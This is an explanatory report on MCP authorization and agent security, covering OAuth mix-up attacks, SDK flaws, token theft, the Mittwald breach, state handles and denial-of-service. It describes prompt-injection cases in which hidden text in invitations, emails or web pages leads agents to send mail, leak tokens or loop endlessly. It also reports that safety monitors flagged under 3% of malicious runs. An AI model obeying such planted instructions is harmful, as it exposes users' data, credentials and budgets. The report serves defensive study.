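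Suppose Priya adds a puzzle server, and an attacker runs both that server and its authorization server. When her client starts to sign in, it records that it is using the attacker's authorization server. The attacker then redirects her browser to the company's real login service, with a request that appears to come from her client. Priya signs in, and the login service returns a code to her client. Because the client's record still names the attacker's authorization server, it sends the code and its PKCE secret to the attacker, who redeems both at the real login service. The `resource` parameter doesn't prevent this attack, known as a mix-up attack, because the attacker wrote the request that reached the login service and could name any server in it.

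The July 2026 revision counters this by having the login service add an `iss` parameter containing its own name to the response, as IETF's *RFC 9207* specifies. The client compares that name with the issuer it recorded at the start. In this attack, the recorded issuer is the attacker's and the name in the response is the company's, so the client stops before sending the code. The comparison is exact, so even an extra trailing slash counts as a mismatch.

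Not every authorization server sends `iss` yet, so the client's action depends on two facts:

| Recorded authorization server's metadata promises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

In a mix-up, the recorded metadata is the attacker's, and the attacker will not promise to send `iss`. Only the last two rows then apply, so Priya's safety depends on whether the company's login service sends `iss`. If it doesn't, her client proceeds and the attack works.

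The revision requires clients to check the `iss` parameter but only recommends that authorization servers send it. Lauber (2026) explains in *SEP-2468*, the proposal behind the rule, that a stricter version would have broken sign-ins at services that don't send it. Under OAuth, clients can instead use a different return address for each issuer, but a client that identifies itself with a fixed web document can't list an address for every issuer it may meet. Announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) called the check a low-cost mitigation and said that a future version would expect clients to reject responses without `iss`. Companies that run their own login service therefore have good reason to start sending it now.

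The revision also protects the credentials that identify the client. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client must store these credentials under their issuer's name, never use them with any other authorization server, and register again if a server moves to a new authorization server.

These rules protect a user only once the host application follows them. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products on the day the revision came out.

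### The flaw in the official Python library

In September 2026 the maintainers of MCP's Python library disclosed a flaw that let a malicious server redirect a client's credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains that the library didn't always check the information a server supplied during discovery. The server could name an authorization server that the attacker ran, or it could supply metadata that named the user's real login service but gave the attacker's address for exchanging codes.

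With the second method, the user would sign in on the genuine page and have no reason for suspicion. The library would then send the attacker the authorization code, the PKCE secret and the client secret, which is a long-lived password that identifies the application. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test and obtained a working token. The blogger felixbillieres describes the same combination of a real sign-in page and a false exchange address in an MCP library.

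The `iss` comparison would not have caught this. The forged metadata names the real login service as the issuer, so the client records that name, and it matches the one the real service later returns. Model Context Protocol warns that the comparison gives no protection if the client took the expected issuer from an unvalidated source. Before the comparison, the client has to check that the metadata belongs to the issuer it names. In the fixed versions, the library works out which login service it expects before it fetches any metadata, and rejects metadata that names a different one.

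| Release line | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

Developers of programs that sign in as themselves, rather than on behalf of a user, must both upgrade and pass an `issuer=` setting that names the login service the credentials belong to. Without this setting, the library still sends the credentials wherever the MCP server points. Only the developer can supply the right name, because no user or browser is involved. Version 1.30.0 warns about the missing setting, but Python hides warnings of that type by default, so a team could install the fix and wrongly believe the problem is solved. The flaw's severity is rated 7.5 out of 10 for these programs, compared with 6.5 where a person has to start the sign-in.

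After upgrading, developers should clear stored client registrations, because the old ones aren't tied to an issuer. If a client may already have connected to an untrusted server, its owner should also change the client secret and revoke its tokens. The flaw didn't affect MCP servers built with the library, or clients that use stdio or attach their own tokens.

Clients can also send fixed API keys to the wrong site. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes another flaw in the same library. If a server redirected the client to a different site, the client followed the redirect and sent its custom headers along, including any API key. With some redirects, it also re-sent the contents of the request.

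### How permissions accumulate

A token can reach the right server and still permit too much, as in the GitHub case. MCP is designed to keep initial access narrow. When the calendar server refuses Priya's first request, it should list the scopes that the request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If the refusal lists none, the client asks for every scope in the server's published metadata. That published list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a developer puts every scope there, clients will request them all at the first sign-in.

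The agent may later need permissions that its token doesn't grant. Suppose Priya's token permits only `events:read` and she asks the assistant to move a meeting. The server replies with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the required scope, `events:write`. The client then makes a step-up request, which sends Priya back to the authorization server to approve a broader token, and repeats the call once she has approved it.

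The client asks for the new scope together with the old ones. If *S* is the set it has requested so far and *C* is the set in the server's reply, the next request is for

*S*′ = *S* ∪ *C*.

This keeps the agent from losing read access when it gains write access, but the union of permissions never shrinks. If Priya asks the agent to move a meeting on Monday, delete one on Tuesday and share her calendar with a client on Wednesday, she may approve each step for a good reason, and the token will then permit all three. On Thursday, even if she only asks what is on her calendar, an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation could get the agent to use any of those permissions.

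The July revision clarified that clients are responsible for this accumulation, but it doesn't specify when they should give permissions up. A careful host could keep a read-only token for everyday use, request a broader one for a single task, and discard the broader one afterwards. That would mean more consent pages, so it makes most sense for permissions such as deleting or sharing. Servers can help by defining scopes narrowly. TheVibeish argues that scopes should correspond to individual tools, so that reading a calendar and sending an email don't require the same level of access. Even then, a scope for `delete_event` would let the client delete any event, not just the one Priya had in mind.

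### A valid token and an unwanted call

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward an invoice to a stranger. The model follows it and calls the mail server's `send_message` tool. The company's login service issued the token, the mail server is its audience, Priya signed in herself, and the scope includes sending. The token passes all four checks, so the server accepts the call.

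MCP's authorization rules can be criticized for identifying the client and the user without checking whether a call is what the user wants. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* similarly objects that the protocol leaves each developer to decide how the server stores credentials and how much control it has over the database behind it. One of the flaws it reports was in a server for Apache Doris, a database system. The server verified the user's token at every connection and had a component for validating queries, but was still open to SQL injection, in which a caller's input becomes part of a database command.

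The maintainers claim less for the rules than critics assume. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says the rules are meant to let clients make requests to restricted servers on behalf of the people who own the data. It presented the July changes as bringing MCP closer to how companies already use OAuth. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the changes as ways to explicitly identify and validate relationships, such as which authorization server issued a client's credentials.

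The maintainers have the stronger argument. An authorization server receives a list of scopes and has no record of what Priya typed. The mail server receives a tool name and some arguments. Only the host has both her request and the proposed call, so the host has to judge whether they match. A valid token in a server's log doesn't prove that Priya wanted the message sent.

A narrower token would still have helped Priya. If it had permitted only reading, the mail server would have refused the call, and the client would have asked her to approve sending email. She might have approved out of habit. But a request to send email during a task that only involves reading is unusual, so she would have had a better chance of noticing the problem than if the message had gone out without a prompt.

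## How long a token stays usable: expiry, refresh, revocation and theft

If a thief copies the token that Priya's assistant uses to access the mail server, the thief's requests pass the same four checks as hers. The damage depends largely on how long the token keeps working.

### Who has to act, from issue to expiry

Suppose the company's login service gives Priya's assistant an access token that lasts one hour. Something can go wrong at every stage of the token's life, and who can prevent it depends on the stage.

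| Stage | What can go wrong | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The token lasts far longer than the task needs | Authorization server |
| Storage | A log, a backup or another program holds a copy | Host, and any server that keeps tokens |
| Use | The client sends the token to the wrong address | Client |
| Refresh | A copied refresh token keeps producing new access tokens | Authorization server and client |
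| Revocation | The MCP server never learns of the cancellation | User or administrator, authorization server and MCP server |
| Expiry | The server accepts the token after its time is up | MCP server |

The Model Context Protocol has firm rules for a few of these stages. Clients must keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. They must send access tokens in a request header, never in a URL's query string, because browser histories and server logs often record URLs. A server must answer an expired token with status 401. The protocol sets no maximum token lifetime, so a company could issue tokens that last a year.

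Revocation needs the most cooperation between services. When Priya clicks "disconnect", the login service marks the token as cancelled in its own records, but the mail server may never check those records. Many tokens contain an expiry time and a signature that a server can check without contacting the login service, so a cancelled token still passes. To detect the cancellation, the mail server has to send the login service a query, known as introspection, to check whether the token is still active.

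### A token stolen at minute 10

Suppose a thief copies Priya's one-hour token at minute 10, and an administrator revokes it at minute 20. The thief's access ends at a different time depending on how the mail server checks credentials:

| What the mail server does | When the thief's access ends | How long the thief had |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the signature and expiry | Minute 60 | 50 minutes |
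| Asks the issuer and reuses each answer for 5 minutes | By minute 25 | At most 15 minutes |
| Accepts a static key with no expiry | When somebody replaces the key | No fixed limit |

In the second row, the server may have asked just before minute 20, heard that the token was active, and relied on that answer until just before minute 25. In general, if the theft happens at time *T*, the revocation at *R* and the expiry at *E*, and the server reuses answers for *C* minutes, the thief has at most

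min(*E*, *R* + *C*) − *T*.

A server can cut traffic to the login service by caching its answers about whether tokens are valid. If 50 users' assistants each make four calls a minute, a server that checks the token on every call sends 200 queries a minute. Caching each answer for five minutes reduces that to about 10. The server also needs a policy for when the login service is unreachable, which is either to refuse everybody or to accept tokens it can't check.

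The example favors revocation because it assumes that somebody notices the theft within ten minutes. If nobody notices for a week, the server that checks with the issuer accepts the token until minute 60, as the first server does. A token with a 15-minute lifetime would have expired at minute 15 on either server, before the administrator did anything. Short lifetimes are therefore more dependable than revocation, but they are awkward for agents.

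### An agent that works overnight

At 18:00, Priya asks the assistant to sort five years of mail, then goes home. At 19:00, the token expires and the mail server returns status 401. The job stops because she isn't at her desk to sign in again.

If the company issued access tokens that last twelve hours, a thief could use a stolen one all night. Refresh tokens let the company issue shorter-lived access tokens instead. The client keeps a refresh token and sends it only to the login service, which returns a new access token without involving Priya. Arcade, a company that builds tool access for agents, gives 15 minutes as an example lifetime for an access token. At that lifetime, a twelve-hour job uses 48 of them. The mail server receives only the access tokens, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't obtain the refresh token.

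The Agentic AI Foundation points out that companies have handled offline access and background jobs for many years, though agents may make them more common. Refreshing a token also renews any extra permissions the agent has accumulated, which is another reason to discard broad grants when a job ends.

Suppose the thief also copies the refresh token. Revoking only the access token at minute 20 achieves little, because the thief can use the refresh token to get a new access token within seconds. The administrator has to revoke the refresh token as well. Otherwise, the thief can keep renewing access until the refresh token expires, which may take weeks.

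Rotation limits this. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the login service cancels it and issues a replacement, and it treats any second use of the old one as a sign of theft:

1. At minute 59, the thief exchanges the stolen refresh token for a new access token and a new refresh token.
2. At minute 60, Priya's client presents the original refresh token, which the thief has already used.
3. The login service can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it cancels every refresh token descended from that sign-in. Priya has to sign in again.
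4. If the mail server checks only signatures and expiry, the thief's last access token still works until minute 119.

Detection depends on both the thief and the legitimate client using the same token. If Priya has stopped using the assistant, her client never presents the old token, and the thief can keep renewing alone. Rotation also causes false alarms. If the login service's reply gets lost, a legitimate client may retry with the old token and trigger the same cancellation. Several copies of an agent that share one refresh token can also trigger it, so a host should have one component renew the token for all of them, particularly if jobs run when nobody is there to sign in again.

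### What the 2026 guidance on refresh tokens changes

Before the July revision, agents often lacked refresh tokens because client developers didn't know how to request them. *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (Dawson, 2026), the proposal behind the new text, lists Cursor, Claude and VS Code among the major clients that weren't explicitly requesting them. Plain OAuth has no standard way for a client to request a refresh token. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, defines a scope for this called `offline_access`, and some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to clients that request that scope.

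Parecki (2026) includes new guidance on refresh tokens among the authorization changes that shipped on 28 July. A client that wants refresh tokens and can store them safely should state in its metadata that it supports them. It may also request the `offline_access` scope if the authorization server lists it. The client must not assume that it will get a refresh token, because the authorization server decides whether to issue one. MCP servers should leave `offline_access` out of their lists of required scopes, since no tool needs the client to have a refresh token.

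The main benefit is fewer interrupted jobs. Dawson also expects a small security benefit, because authorization servers can avoid giving long-lived tokens to clients that have no use for them. However, a malicious client can falsely claim support, because clients describe themselves. Dawson suggests that authorization servers add checks such as a list of permitted domains.

The NSA complained in May that MCP relied on bearer tokens without specifying how to refresh them, revoke them or control their reuse, and that the core specification didn't require any such management. The July text partly addresses the complaint about refresh by explaining how to request refresh tokens and requiring clients to protect them, but it doesn't require anyone to issue them. It changes very little about revocation. An MCP server may still accept a revoked token until it expires, as in the first row of the example.

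The NSA's criticism about token reuse was too strong. MCP requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop programs, OAuth 2.1 requires refresh tokens to be either rotated or cryptographically bound to the client. The 2025 revision that the NSA cites was also built on OAuth 2.1. However, developers have to follow a reference to another standard to find the rule on refresh tokens, and it doesn't prevent a thief from reusing an access token.

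Dawson considered adding guidance for authorization servers but left that to the OAuth and OpenID Connect standards. This keeps MCP from contradicting those standards, but the authorization server also sets token lifetimes, rotates tokens and records revocations. A company that wants short-lived tokens therefore has to configure its authorization server to issue them.

### The Mittwald breach

In autumn 2026 an attacker stole working credentials through a company's MCP server. Mittwald, a German hosting provider for web agencies, ran the server so that customers could connect AI assistants to mStudio, its control panel for websites. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, relays the company's disclosure that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server, went undetected for eight days and compromised 56 customer projects. David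 (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, sets out the timeline that Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, published on 7 November:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests the flaw |
| From 23 October | The attacker registers test accounts, behaves like an ordinary customer and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
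| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker and disables mStudio logins and SSH, a method of remote access |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined the 56 projects, and repeated scans find no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH come back |

According to Mittwald, the attacker read session tokens but no passwords. These tokens kept customers signed in to mStudio and are different from the protocol session identifiers that MCP removed in July. Each token gave access to mStudio with the customer's own rights, including every project the customer could reach, which for an agency could mean many clients' websites. As David explains, two-factor authentication doesn't help against a stolen token, because the service checked the password and second factor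 when it issued the token.

Mittwald revoked all the tokens, blocked API keys as a precaution, brought in outside forensic experts and informed the authorities. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), customers who used the MCP server after 27 October should assume a compromise, change their passwords, delete any API or SSH keys they don't recognise, and replace the credentials stored in their projects for databases, mail accounts and outside services. They should look especially for SSH users they didn't create.

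That last step matters because a thief can use a temporary token to create access that outlasts it. An SSH user added by the attacker, or a database password copied from a project, would still work after Mittwald had revoked every session token. A short token lifetime would have left less time for this, but adding a user takes only seconds. Mittwald hasn't published how long its tokens lasted. The attacker may also have been able to get new tokens as old ones expired, for as long as the server remained exploitable.

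Mittwald's forensic work found that the attacker compromised the 56 projects and stole session tokens, but no outside party has published a check of these findings. Meyer suspects that the attacker used AI tools because log entries were only seconds apart, though Martin notes that ordinary scripts can also work faster than a person. It is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an MCP library, so other operators can't yet tell whether their servers have it too. Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published customer data, and is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker opened their files, databases or mailboxes.

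A second attack came on the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald told reporters that it had found no sign of access to internal systems. KIberblick wrote on 13 November that the MCP server was still offline and that the detailed report Mittwald had announced for that week hadn't appeared.

### Keys that nobody replaces

Mittwald could revoke every token because it had issued them all. Many MCP servers instead hold a static key for another company's service, and that key works until somebody replaces it. A local server often keeps its key in a configuration file.

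Astrix Security's 2025 survey of about 5,200 open-source MCP servers found that 53% relied on static secrets such as API keys and personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth. Those figures predate the July revision. In a 2026 scan of live remote servers by Zhou and colleagues, static keys and OAuth were each used by roughly 30%. Astrix examined published code, much of it probably for servers that run on a user's own machine, so the difference doesn't prove that developers moved from keys to OAuth. Both counts suggest that static keys are still very common.

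In a 2025 analysis, the security company Trend Micro described MCP configuration files as a considerable risk to companies' private data. It found that developers either write the data source's credentials into the server or supply them when it starts. The second option is safer because developers can publish the code without publishing the credentials, but neither option gives the credentials an expiry date.

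Hosting services collect many such keys in one place. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a flaw in a popular MCP hosting service that gave access to sensitive files and to an administrative credential with excessive permissions. An attacker could reach more than 3,000 hosted servers and the API keys that users had entrusted to them. The host fixed the flaw quickly.

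A server can also leak its token in normal use. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes a server for Contentful, a service that stores website content. The server's export and import tools let the model choose the address of the Contentful service, and the server attached its own personal access token to every request it sent there. An attacker who could influence the address, for example through an injected instruction, could have the token sent to a machine they chose. An OAuth access token would have leaked in the same way but expired on its own.

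The owner of a leaked key has to notice the leak, create a new key, install it everywhere the old one was used and then cancel the old one. People put off the last two steps because a forgotten program may stop working. Keeping a list of which servers use which key makes replacement much less risky, as does practising it before a leak.

### A basket number that works like a password

The handles that replaced MCP's session identifiers in July can become a new kind of credential. Alexander (2026), who proposed the change in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains that client developers had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A shopping basket tied to a session could therefore disappear between two calls or be shared by unrelated conversations.

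Under the new design, a tool called `create_basket` returns a handle, and the model includes it in later calls:

```
{"name": "checkout",
 "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"}}
```

A server can look up this basket in two ways:

```
baskets["bsk_a1b2c3"]
baskets["priya:bsk_a1b2c3"]
```

If the server checks only the handle, anybody who has it can check out Priya's basket, so the handle is a bearer credential. The server can prevent this by combining the handle with Priya's identity, which it takes from her verified access token. Somebody else who presents the same handle then gets nothing. Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, reports that the specification's new section on handle hijacking asks servers to store state under both the user's ID and the handle. The specification's earlier advice on session identifiers was nearly identical.

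The first method is more dangerous with a handle than with an access token, because the handle is in the conversation, where the model sees it. The host sends an access token in a header, outside the model's context. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts that one agent writes for another. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a web page for the model to pass the handle to a different tool. Saved conversations keep handles too, which is useful when Priya reopens a chat on another device, but anyone else who reads that chat also gets the handle.

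An MCP server can keep real credentials out of the conversation by pausing a tool call and sending the user to a separate browser page. Arcade explains that passwords, payment details and OAuth tokens then don't pass through the client or the model. This method can't replace handles, because the model needs them to choose between baskets.

Some servers don't ask users to sign in, so they can check only that a user has the handle. For these, Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. The short handle in the example would be far too weak here. Six lower-case letters and digits allow 36⁶ combinations, or about 2.2 billion. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in about 25 days, and would find a valid basket much sooner if there were many. Trying 2¹²⁸ combinations at the same speed would take more than 10²⁷ years. Randomness doesn't protect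 a handle that somebody has copied from a chat.

Someone also has to manage how long handles last. Agentic AI Foundation points out that a basket needs an owner, an expiry time and a way to be cleaned up, and that session timeouts no longer do this. Alexander replies that sessions never did so reliably, because real clients ended them at times unrelated to the conversation. That is a fair defence of the redesign, but if a developer forgets to add an expiry time, the server will keep old baskets usable indefinitely.

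Alexander sees an advantage in letting a user share a handle with a colleague or another agent. A server that stores baskets only under their owner's name can't allow that. To support sharing, it would need a list of who can open each basket. Google Docs works similarly, with the link identifying the document and the list determining who can open it. This is more work than treating the handle as a secret link, but Priya could then remove one colleague's access without creating a new basket.

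### Tying a token to its holder

A proof-of-possession token works only if the client can show that it also holds a private key. One standard for this is DPoP, short for demonstrating proof of possession:

1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When the client asks for an access token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the login service writes a hash of the public key into the token.
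3. For every request, the client signs a short statement containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The server checks the signature against the key named in the token. It rejects statements that are too old, and it can also reject any identifier that it has already seen.

Somebody who finds Priya's token in a log can't use it, because the log doesn't contain her client's private key. In the earlier example, a thief who copied only the token at minute 10 couldn't have used it, so nobody would have needed to notice the theft and revoke the token.

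MCP doesn't require any of this. The July text on authorization doesn't list DPoP among its standards, and it specifies that clients send their tokens as ordinary bearer tokens. A company that wants proof of possession needs a login service, a client and a server that all support it, so it is realistic mainly where one company controls all three.

The operational burden is moderate. Creating a signature takes very little time, but the client has to protect a key, and the clocks on both sides must roughly agree. To catch a repeated statement, the server has to store recent identifiers. If it accepts statements up to 60 seconds old and handles 500 requests a second, it must store about 30,000 identifiers. Every copy of the server must also share that list, or an attacker could send a captured request to a copy that has no record of it. The July revision had just removed the need to share session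 records in this way.

A DPoP statement covers the method and address of a request but not its body. This gap matters more for MCP than for most web services because many web services use a different address for each operation, whereas an MCP client sends every tool call as a POST to the same address. An attacker who intercepted a request before it reached the server could therefore keep the signed statement and replace a call to `read_message` with one to `delete_message`. Encryption normally prevents this, but a compromised proxy that decrypts traffic could still do it.

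The message signatures the NSA recommends would close that gap, because each one could cover the tool's name and arguments. The agency also suggests including data that reveals a replay, which would stop an attacker from recording a valid payment request and resending it. However, MCP has no standard format for such signatures. A company could add them between its own clients and servers, but another company's server wouldn't be able to check them.

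Mittwald hasn't described the flaw, so it is impossible to say whether proof of possession would have protected its customers. If the private keys had been on customers' machines, the session tokens alone would have been useless to the attacker. If the MCP server had held the keys because it contacted mStudio on customers' behalf, an attacker who could read tokens there might also have been able to read the keys or get the server to sign requests.

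Proof of possession doesn't protect against injected instructions, because Priya's own client signs whatever call the model produces. For most companies, short-lived access tokens and rotating refresh tokens are the better first step, since common login services already support them. Proof of possession is worth the extra work for servers that move money or manage other people's accounts, where a thief could do lasting damage within a few minutes.

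## Denial of service against servers, agents and budgets

A caller with a valid, narrow credential can still do damage by consuming too many resources. Denial of service against an ordinary website usually exhausts the server. Against an agent, it can also prevent the agent from finishing its task or use up the money of whoever pays for the model. Model providers typically charge by the token, which here means a word or part of a word, not an access token.

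| Target | Who can attack it | What the victim observes |
|---|---|---|
| A server's processor, memory, disk and connections | Anyone who can send it requests, directly or through an agent | Slow replies, errors or a crash |
| The agent's ability to finish | A malicious server, or the author of a page or document the agent reads | A task that drags on, or stops at a limit without an answer |
| The owner's money | The same attackers, and customers who pay a flat fee | Perhaps nothing until the bill arrives, because the answer is correct |

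One attack can hit all three. A person's attention can also run out, as the evidence on approval fatigue showed.

### Exhausting a server

In a request flood, an attacker sends more requests than the server can handle, so honest callers wait or get errors. Counting requests helps against floods, and controls at the network edge can do some of this, but many other attacks need only a few requests.

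A single malformed message can take down a server if the software doesn't handle the resulting error. MCP's official Python library had a flaw of this kind before version 1.9.4 (CVE-2025-53366). A malformed request could make a server unavailable until somebody restarted it.

Other inputs are slow to process because some text-matching patterns can divide them in many ways, and the software tries every way before it reports that there is no match. If each extra character doubles the work, 30 characters can require about a billion attempts. CVE-2026-0621 describes a slow pattern in versions of the official TypeScript library up to 1.25.1, where a crafted resource address could freeze the whole process.

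Tool schemas create a similar risk, and here the server can be the attacker. The server writes the schema, and a client or gateway may use it to check a call before sending it. The July 2026 revision of MCP warns implementers about schema depth, validation time and external references:

- A schema can refer to itself, so a few lines can describe data nested to any depth, and a validator may run out of memory while following it.
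- A schema can offer alternatives at each level. With two alternatives at each of 20 levels, a naive validator may make about a million checks.
- A schema can point to another schema at a web address. A validator that fetches it may wait on a slow machine chosen by the attacker, or contact an address inside the company's network.

A client can refuse external references in a tool's schema and limit the depth and time of validation. It would then also reject some legitimate tools, such as one whose schema describes a long tax form with many nested sections.

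Recursive tasks multiply work inside the system. If a research tool can split a question into three parts and call itself on each, one question can become 1,093 tasks after six rounds, 729 of them in the last round. An outsider needs to send only the first request. The remedy is to pass a depth counter and a shared budget to every subtask, so that splitting the work doesn't create new allowances.

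### Valid requests that fill memory and disk

A denial-of-service attack is hardest to refuse when it uses requests the system was built to serve. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for such attacks on 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. They assumed an attacker who can only type into the agent's chat interface. Their program searched each agent's code for operations that store data, had a language model write ordinary-sounding requests that would reach those operations, and refined the requests until the agent stopped responding.

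The program found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. So far, 15 of the flaws have entries in the public catalogue, all in three projects: AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI. How an attacker exploits a flaw depends on when the agent frees what it has stored:

| When the agent frees the data | Example | How an attacker exhausts it |
|---|---|---|
| After each request | One agent loaded every web page it was asked for into memory, even the same page repeatedly | One request that names a large page 1,000 times |
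| At the end of a conversation | Another kept every database result in a history that, by default, it never sent to the model | Many requests in one conversation |
| Never | A third left downloaded files on disk | Many short conversations |

In the second example, the model's context limit would normally have stopped the conversation, but it never applied because the history stayed outside the context. The third agent limited the number of requests in a conversation and stopped any download after 30 seconds, which allowed about 300 MB. But the attacker could start a new conversation each time, and the old files remained, so 34 such downloads would fill a 10 GB disk. The researchers gave 10 GB to agents that didn't specify a minimum. A larger disk would take longer to fill, but the files would still accumulate.

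The study reports that its program found 94.7% of the flaws, but that total includes only flaws that were already known. The researchers also checked 103 of the places in the code that the program had not flagged, and two were vulnerable. At that rate, the roughly 2,000 places they examined would contain around 40 more flaws, about as many as the program found. The true detection rate could well be closer to half, though two cases are very little evidence.

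An attacker can also avoid the blame. Luo and colleagues point out that someone could nearly fill a disk and leave the next ordinary user to take up the remaining space. The maintainer's records would then link the failure to that user instead of the attacker.

### Why thirty calls cost far more than ten times three

An agent generally sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. Suppose the first turn reads *c* tokens, and each turn adds *d* tokens of requests and results. The second turn then reads *c* + *d*, the third reads *c* + 2*d*, and so on. After *n* turns, the model has read

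*n*·*c* + *d*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. The second part grows with the square of the number of turns. This table uses *c* = 2,000 and *d* = 1,000:

| Turns | Input tokens read | Charge in full-price tokens, if repeated text costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 16,400 |
| 30 | 495,000 | 77,400 |

Ten times as many turns therefore use 55 times as much input. Many providers charge less for text the model has just read, which is known as prompt caching. If the discount were 90%, for example, the input would cost about 17 times as much instead of 55. The formula also stops applying when the conversation fills the model's context or the host replaces old turns with a summary.

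One large result has a similar effect. If a tool returns 20,000 unnecessary tokens at turn 2 of a 30-turn task, the model reads them again in each of the next 28 turns, which adds 560,000 tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats this repeated reading as one of three main ways to drain an agent's budget and cites *Persistent Billable State* (2026) as a study of these recurring costs. The other two are oversized results, which can also provoke long replies, and repeated errors that keep the agent retrying. An attacker can therefore waste money without making any single step look outrageous.

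### A server that delays the right answer

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) showed how a tool server can lengthen a chain of calls while the final answer stays correct. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who counted servers without sign-in.) The attacker controls only one MCP server. The server keeps the tool's name but uses its text to present the job as several stages, each requiring a long output from the agent, and returns the true result only after the last stage. A search program tried many small changes of wording and kept those that produced the longest runs without stopping the agent from completing the task.

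The experiment used six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral Large. The tasks were 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, each needing one tool. All runs took place in a simulator with fixed tool results.

| | Normal server | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per request, by model and benchmark | 87 to 1,298 | 57,255 to 90,298 |
| Correct answers | 84% to 100% | At least 76% to 96% |
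| Peak use of the graphics memory that holds conversations | Typically under 1% | 35% to 74% |

The figures for correct answers under attack are minimums, because the researchers counted only long runs that were correct, not any shorter ones that may also have been correct.

The largest increase, 658 times, came from Mistral Large on BFCL, where a normal request needed only 87 output tokens. This combination also produced the fewest tokens under attack, so the ratio was high mainly because the normal task needed so few. The ratio also excludes input tokens, so it doesn't measure the increase in total cost. Even the smallest increase was about 66 times, which is still a serious cost for a service with many users.

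The attack also cut the speed of a harmless workload on the same machines by about half. A company that runs its own models could therefore first notice the attack as slow service, without any complaints about the answers.

The researchers tried to detect the malicious runs with a filter for unnatural text in the request and the tool's response, but it found nothing outside the range of normal tool descriptions. They also asked the model to monitor itself and had two safety models judge the full record of each run. These monitors flagged less than 3% of the malicious runs. This is unsurprising, because safety models look for harmful content, and a long list produced as part of a procedure isn't harmful.

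The automated search helped the attack but wasn't essential. A version that the researchers wrote by hand had lower success rates but still produced about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per request. *OTora* describes another attack that inflates the agent's reasoning or tool use while preserving the correct answer, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one experiment.

### Text that keeps an agent working

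An attacker may not need to run a server. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts misleading text into material an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent concludes its task is unfinished. In most agents, the model that reads outside text also decides when to stop, so the text can influence that decision.

They tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a collection of practical questions for assistants. Ten fixed strategies multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average, ranging from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o mini. A few strategies had no effect on some models or shortened the run. Agents tended to resist better on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, than on open-ended ones, presumably because they have a clearer reason to stop.

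LoopTrap first probes how a model tends to behave, then writes text tailored to the task. It raised the average increase in steps to 3.57 times, with a peak of 25 times, and total tokens rose 3.93 times. It at least doubled the number of steps, the criterion for success, in 86.3% of the combinations of agent and task.

That percentage describes a persistent attacker. LoopTrap had 20 rounds for each combination, with up to three attempts in each, and needed only one success. It also read the agent's reasoning after a failed attempt, so a real attacker would have to rehearse on a copy of the agent. Someone who posts a single untested page would probably do worse. The experiment used simulated tool results and measured the length of the runs, so it can't show whether the final answers stayed correct.

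### A truthful tool and a reasonable request

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different attacker, a customer of a business service that includes an agent. Customers pay a subscription, and the provider pays for the model. Customers may also propose tools, which the provider reviews.

In one case, the customer asks the agent to create a channel for a team and to make sure, before stopping, that the company's staff directory has finished updating. The customer has also added a tool that reports the directory's status accurately and completes every call normally. But other changes keep arriving, so the update stays pending and the agent keeps checking. With Qwen3.8-27B, the number of tool calls rose from 5 to 200, the test's limit, although the agent had created the channel long before.

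The researchers ran controls that show why both parts matter:

| Condition (Qwen, limit of 40 turns) | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Original request, with the extra tool available | 4 |
| Altered request, no new directory changes | 5 |
| Altered request, ten further changes and then none | 37 |
| Altered request, changes never stop | 40, the limit |
| Altered request, tool checks only the changes present at the first call | 22 |

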